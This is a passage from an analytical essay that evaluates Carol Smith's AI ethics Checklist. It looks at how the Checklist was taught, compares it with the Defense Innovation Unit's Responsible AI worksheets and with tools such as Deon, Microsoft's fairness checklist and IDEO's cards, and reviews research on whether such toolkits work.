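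These findings are about careful reasoning, but the researchers gave all the participants a problem to work on. A team looking for harms has to come up with the problem itself. The closest result comes from the jury research. OpenStax's *Diverse Teams Hold Court* reports that racially mixed groups exchanged a wider range of information than all-white ones. But jurors discussing a video have a very different task from designers imagining a product's future. The experiments are better evidence that a diverse team will carefully check a data set or a proposed safeguard than that it will list more harms.

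Smith's slide also quotes the article's claim that people "become more aware of their own potential biases". Rock and Grant were describing what employers can achieve by making their workforce more diverse, and the link beside the claim leads to Rock's own institute rather than to one of the experiments.

The thermostat example is a better argument for Smith's position because it doesn't depend on diverse groups being smarter in general. Some people know about a danger from experience, and a team without that experience has to learn about it another way. Since no team can include everyone its product will affect, the example supports user research as much as diverse hiring. For example, a researcher who visited a few homes before SmartPackage's release would probably have found a household with more than one person.

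## Use, teaching and comparison with other toolkits

Smith has recommended the Checklist to several audiences since she published it, but the records of her talks don't show that any team worked through it on a real system.

### Talks and teaching

In February 2020, Smith presented her framework at the RSA Conference, a large annual computer security event. She proposed that an organization adopting it start with one team, hold an abusability workshop and spread the practice within three months, and measure its progress at six months.

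Starting with one team is sensible because that team can find out which items confuse people before others have to use them. But few teams finish an AI system in three months, so on this schedule other teams would adopt the method before anyone knew whether it had improved the first team's product. At six months, an organization could easily count workshops and completed checklists, but it would learn more by counting the designs that teams had changed because of them.

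O'Neill had read the Checklist before he interviewed Smith in December 2020, and he linked to it in his show notes. A year after its publication, Smith still called it "something I've been working on". She also mentioned a workshop she had taught a few days earlier, but didn't say that the participants used the Checklist.

Smith's January 2022 slides for the Center for Clinical Standards and Quality, part of the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, come closest to a lesson plan. Besides SmartPackage, they include an exercise in which people pick a fairly new technology, such as self-checkout kiosks, implants or drone delivery, brainstorm its benefits and vulnerabilities, then invent an abuse scenario and a *Black Mirror* episode. Smith also lists questions for an organization that wants to write its own guidance, including whether different departments need different rules and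 what to do about job losses.

Neither these slides nor the O'Neill interview describes a team using the Checklist on a real product. For her talk at the conference on AI in government later that year, Smith changed the relevant slide's heading from "Checklist" to "Prompt conversations" and wrote of "checklists" in the plural, which suggests that she cared more about the conversation than about which checklist started it.

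The Checklist's inclusion in Tidjon and Khomh's 2022 survey is also weak evidence that people use it. They chose their sources for reliability, recency and geographic diversity, so a tool could qualify without having been used.

Smith later led a Software Engineering Institute project for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that included a plan for testing its tools. *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023), the project's opening presentation, sets out the plan. Smith and a design researcher, Katie Robinson, would first study how groups across the Defense Department might use templates for assessing impacts and harms. They would then build prototypes, have development teams try them from April 2024, and deliver improved versions by October. They assumed from the start that different systems, settings and users need different assessments, whereas the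 Checklist is one short document for everybody. The presentation doesn't mention the Checklist, but the same kind of trial would suit it well.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

Smith also worked on the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) Responsible AI Guidelines, and their use is much better documented. The DIU awards contracts for prototypes of commercial technology that the military might adopt. In March 2020 it began working out how to apply the Defense Department's AI principles to these projects, and it released the guidelines in November 2021.

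According to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) spent 18 months working with researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), consulting with companies, academics and officials, and testing the guidelines. SEI (2022) credits Smith and her colleague Alexandrea Van Deusen with helping to develop them. Smith and DIU's Jared Dunnmon said in a statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines* that DIU staff drafted the guidelines "in collaboration with" SEI researchers. Smith shows the guidelines in her January 2022 slides, some way after the Checklist, but she doesn't say that they were developed from it.

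The guidelines follow a project through planning, development and deployment. MeriTalk describes these phases as designing a system to solve a given problem, repeatedly writing and evaluating its code, and putting it to use. Each phase has a flowchart and a worksheet with questions, including whom the system might harm and how. In VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), a DIU spokesperson said that, unlike most ethics guidelines, these were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

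DIU's process mainly adds outside review to a short checklist. A team that uses Smith's document makes its own promises and decides for itself whether it has kept them. Under DIU's process, a company writes out its answers and DIU staff review them, and the contract may require the company to submit a worksheet that DIU accepts. Because the process has phases, people also return to the questions once there is something to inspect.

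Eleven companies tried the process in 2022, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the difficulties. Several first drafts were too short for anyone to judge whether the project complied. One company didn't want to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality and said it wanted a description of the metrics, not source code. Other companies consulted their lawyers because they couldn't tell whether the guidelines were legal requirements.

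Some of these companies gave very short answers even though a customer was waiting to read them. This should worry anyone who plans to use the Checklist, because a team whose answers no one will read will be even more tempted to tick an item and move on.

But having a reader takes a lot of time and staff. DIU roughly estimates two to six hours per worksheet, or six to eighteen for all three, and expects the time to vary a lot with the project's risk. Each project also had a program manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team with technical and ethical expertise. DIU had tried to keep the process light and still called the demand on people "considerable". A small company would struggle to copy this process but could start using the Checklist right away.

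Smith and Dunnmon wrote in their statement that the work had accelerated programs and helped avoid bad outcomes. DIU also noticed that companies that understood responsible AI well tended to perform better overall. This doesn't show that the guidelines helped, since a competent company may be good at both. DIU concluded only that a strategy for responsible AI is a useful sign of technical competence when choosing a contractor.

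Its definition of success is modest too, since a completed process means only that people have raised and documented problems, not necessarily that they have solved them. After deployment, the Defense Department often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a company's system, and its customers rarely set money aside for this. A better worksheet can't solve that problem, and Smith's demand for constant monitoring would run into it as well, so a team should budget for monitoring when it promises to do it.

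The Defense Department has since assembled a larger toolkit. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists removing barriers to the adoption of AI among the benefits of the department's approach. Faster adoption is a reasonable goal for a buyer, but it is in tension with the warning in Smith's slides that "just because you can, doesn't mean you should." If the people running an ethics review are also supposed to speed up adoption, they may find it hard to recommend dropping a project.

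### Deon, Microsoft's checklist and IDEO's cards

Civilian teams could choose from several other tools at about the time the Checklist appeared. Three of them are useful comparisons because they are meant for different people and different points in a project.

Deon, from the company DrivenData, is a checklist for data scientists and engineers. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, classify it as a checklist that follows the stages of a project. They think such checklists may be easier to put into practice, although many have obvious gaps. For example, a British government workbook they examined covers only data collection and analysis.

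Smith groups her commitments by theme, which helps a team see the whole problem at the start, including matters unrelated to data. But a programmer in the fourth month of the welfare project can't tell from the theme "respectful and secure" what she should do this week, so someone has to turn the commitments into a timetable.

Madaio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, designed their AI Fairness Checklist around six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch. Their first draft had between six and fourteen items per stage. Many are tasks, such as "Define fairness criteria" and later "Assess fairness criteria". A team that does the first task produces criteria that a colleague can use to check the second. It is harder to check whether a team has kept a promise to value respect. The AI Fairness Checklist has a narrower scope, however, so a team would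 need another tool to plan a shutdown or secure its passwords.

IDEO, a design firm, published a set of cards in May 2019. Sampson and Chapman (2019), in *AI Needs an Ethical Compass. This Tool Can Help*, trace them to a project for a company that insured doctors against liability. The client wanted to make patients safer by learning from past incidents. A design researcher, a business designer and a data scientist were discussing the project at a bar when they began to worry that their work could cause harm, for example by raising doctors' premiums. This is close to the conversation Smith wants, among the mix of professions she recommends. Cards suit such a conversation, but they leave no written record for an inspector unless somebody takes notes.

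The tools also differ in who does the work. Data scientists can check a data set with Deon, but they may have no say over the release date. Madaio and colleagues drew a storyboard in which a product manager adapts the fairness checklist to the team's circumstances, shares it and makes sure people use it. Smith addresses the whole team and doesn't specify who would do the product manager's job.

A team can use more than one toolkit. Smith's own reading list includes an article by IDEO staff with activities for data scientists and other designers. The welfare team could use the cards or the Checklist at its first meeting and then follow a list organized by stage.

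### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

The fairness checklist came out of one of the more careful early studies of such tools. Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, working on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist, then held 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. In the first round of workshops, participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and colored dots on those that would be especially easy or hard to carry out.

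Attention to fairness at these companies often depended on a few passionate individuals with no regular process to support them. The practitioners thought a checklist could help these people by making their concerns part of the routine, but only if it fitted the way the team already worked and the organization supported it. These are the opinions of prospective users, and Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether teams with a checklist built fairer systems.

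The history of other checklists makes the opinions credible. After several airline crashes in the 1980s involving the misuse of checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped or bundled items they thought other checks made redundant, and sometimes missed critical actions as a result. Aircraft manufacturers had written many of the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Some surgeons initially refused to use checklists at all.

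Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI ethics than aviation or surgery. Engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list beforehand. Smith's checklist has the same purpose, so leaving out many possible harms is not a serious flaw. But there is little research on whether the engineers' checklists work.

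The criticism about organizational support applies more strongly. Smith told O'Neill she hoped that enough people "at the ground-level" would do this work for ethics to become part of the product. She was relying on the same kind of passionate individuals that Madaio and colleagues found struggling. Her advice that leaders make it safe to speak up partly addresses this, but she gives less help with fitting the Checklist into a team's routine, such as deciding which regular meeting should cover it or who should bring it back after a redesign.

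Madaio and colleagues also criticize checklists that reduce complicated decisions to yes-or-no questions, because people may treat completing them as simple compliance. Smith avoids this with her five difficult questions, since a team can't answer "Who could be hurt?" with a tick. Her promises are more prone to this problem, because a team can tick "explained" without discussing who needs the explanation.

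Smith seems aware of the limits of checklists. O'Neill remarked that a designer has to do research to learn how much evidence users need from an AI system, and that this is "not a checklist item". Smith agreed, and added that a technician fixing a system needs very different information from the person using it.

### Power and people outside the team

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, asked whom the makers of such tools expect to do the work. In May and June 2021 they searched for toolkits as a practitioner might and also looked through recent research. They found 57 candidates and studied 27 closely. They looked for tools that people were likely to be using, judging by signs such as a high search ranking or a place on practitioners' own lists of resources.

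Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also advised those staff to involve a wider range of people, but few explained how. The toolkits also gave little guidance on power within an organization, such as what an engineer should do when raising a concern would delay a product her manager wants to ship.

Smith's document does better on the first point. She wants a mixed team that includes social scientists and designers, and her question about shifting power isn't technical. But that question is about the system's effect on the world, so it doesn't help a junior developer whose manager ignores the team's answer. Wong and colleagues recommend that makers of toolkits treat ethics as a problem for collective action. A joint agreement is a small step in that direction, because several people can object together more safely than one can alone.

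Smith only partly answers the complaint about outsiders. In her slides, she asks the team to consider abuse from the perspective of frequently marginalized groups, but a team can do this without meeting anyone from those groups and may imagine their perspective badly. She also recommends user research, but a hurried team could do the exercise and skip the research. The welfare office could prevent this by promising that at least ten claimants will try the system and comment on it before release.

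### Newer evidence

*Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature and concluded that guidelines for responsible AI "currently fail to impact practice". The review attributes this partly to guidelines being too abstract, values being hard to choose and reconcile, and success being hard to measure. Smith tried to make principles less abstract by turning them into questions, but she leaves the other two problems to the team.

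Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence that people can use them easily and that they work. To show that a method works, they require evidence that using it causes the desired effect, such as finding problems in a system. Smith's experience and the popularity of her talks can't meet that standard, and a survey in which teams said they enjoyed the discussion wouldn't either.

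Kim and colleagues' own method is far more elaborate than the Checklist. People from outside the team interview everyone with a stake in the system, compare the system with a rubric of good practice and write a report with recommendations. A matrix shows how much responsibility each group has at each stage. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves and say larger and longer studies are necessary.

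They chose outside evaluators to avoid conflicts of interest. By that standard, the Checklist is a poor way to evaluate a finished system, because the team would be judging its own work. This conflict matters less at the first meeting, when the team is still deciding what to build and has no work to defend.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, still use a checklist, which covers seven requirements for trustworthy AI set out by a European expert group. It is mainly meant to help people who don't know where to begin on a complicated project, and it is deliberately incomplete. Groups of up to seven debate which issues are serious, which is meant to discourage them from just ticking boxes. A session lasts about three hours, including half an hour of theory, 90 minutes of group work and a discussion where groups explain their choices to one another.

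Prégent and Grinbaum give this debate more structure than Smith gives her conversations. Participants choose the most serious issues, connect each one to a requirement, and pick measures from a prepared list to address it. They may adapt the list or add to it. If there is time, they look for conflicts, such as an audit log that makes a system more accountable but puts people's privacy at risk.

The prepared list would be a useful addition to the Checklist. Prégent and Grinbaum cite a recent survey in which practitioners had particular trouble translating ethical requirements into design measures. Smith's exercises help a team notice a possible harm, but the team then has to think of the remedy itself. In the early pilots of the European training, participants struggled even with the earlier step of saying which requirement an issue fell under. A team that meets for an hour with only the Checklist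 and no facilitator will probably have the same trouble.
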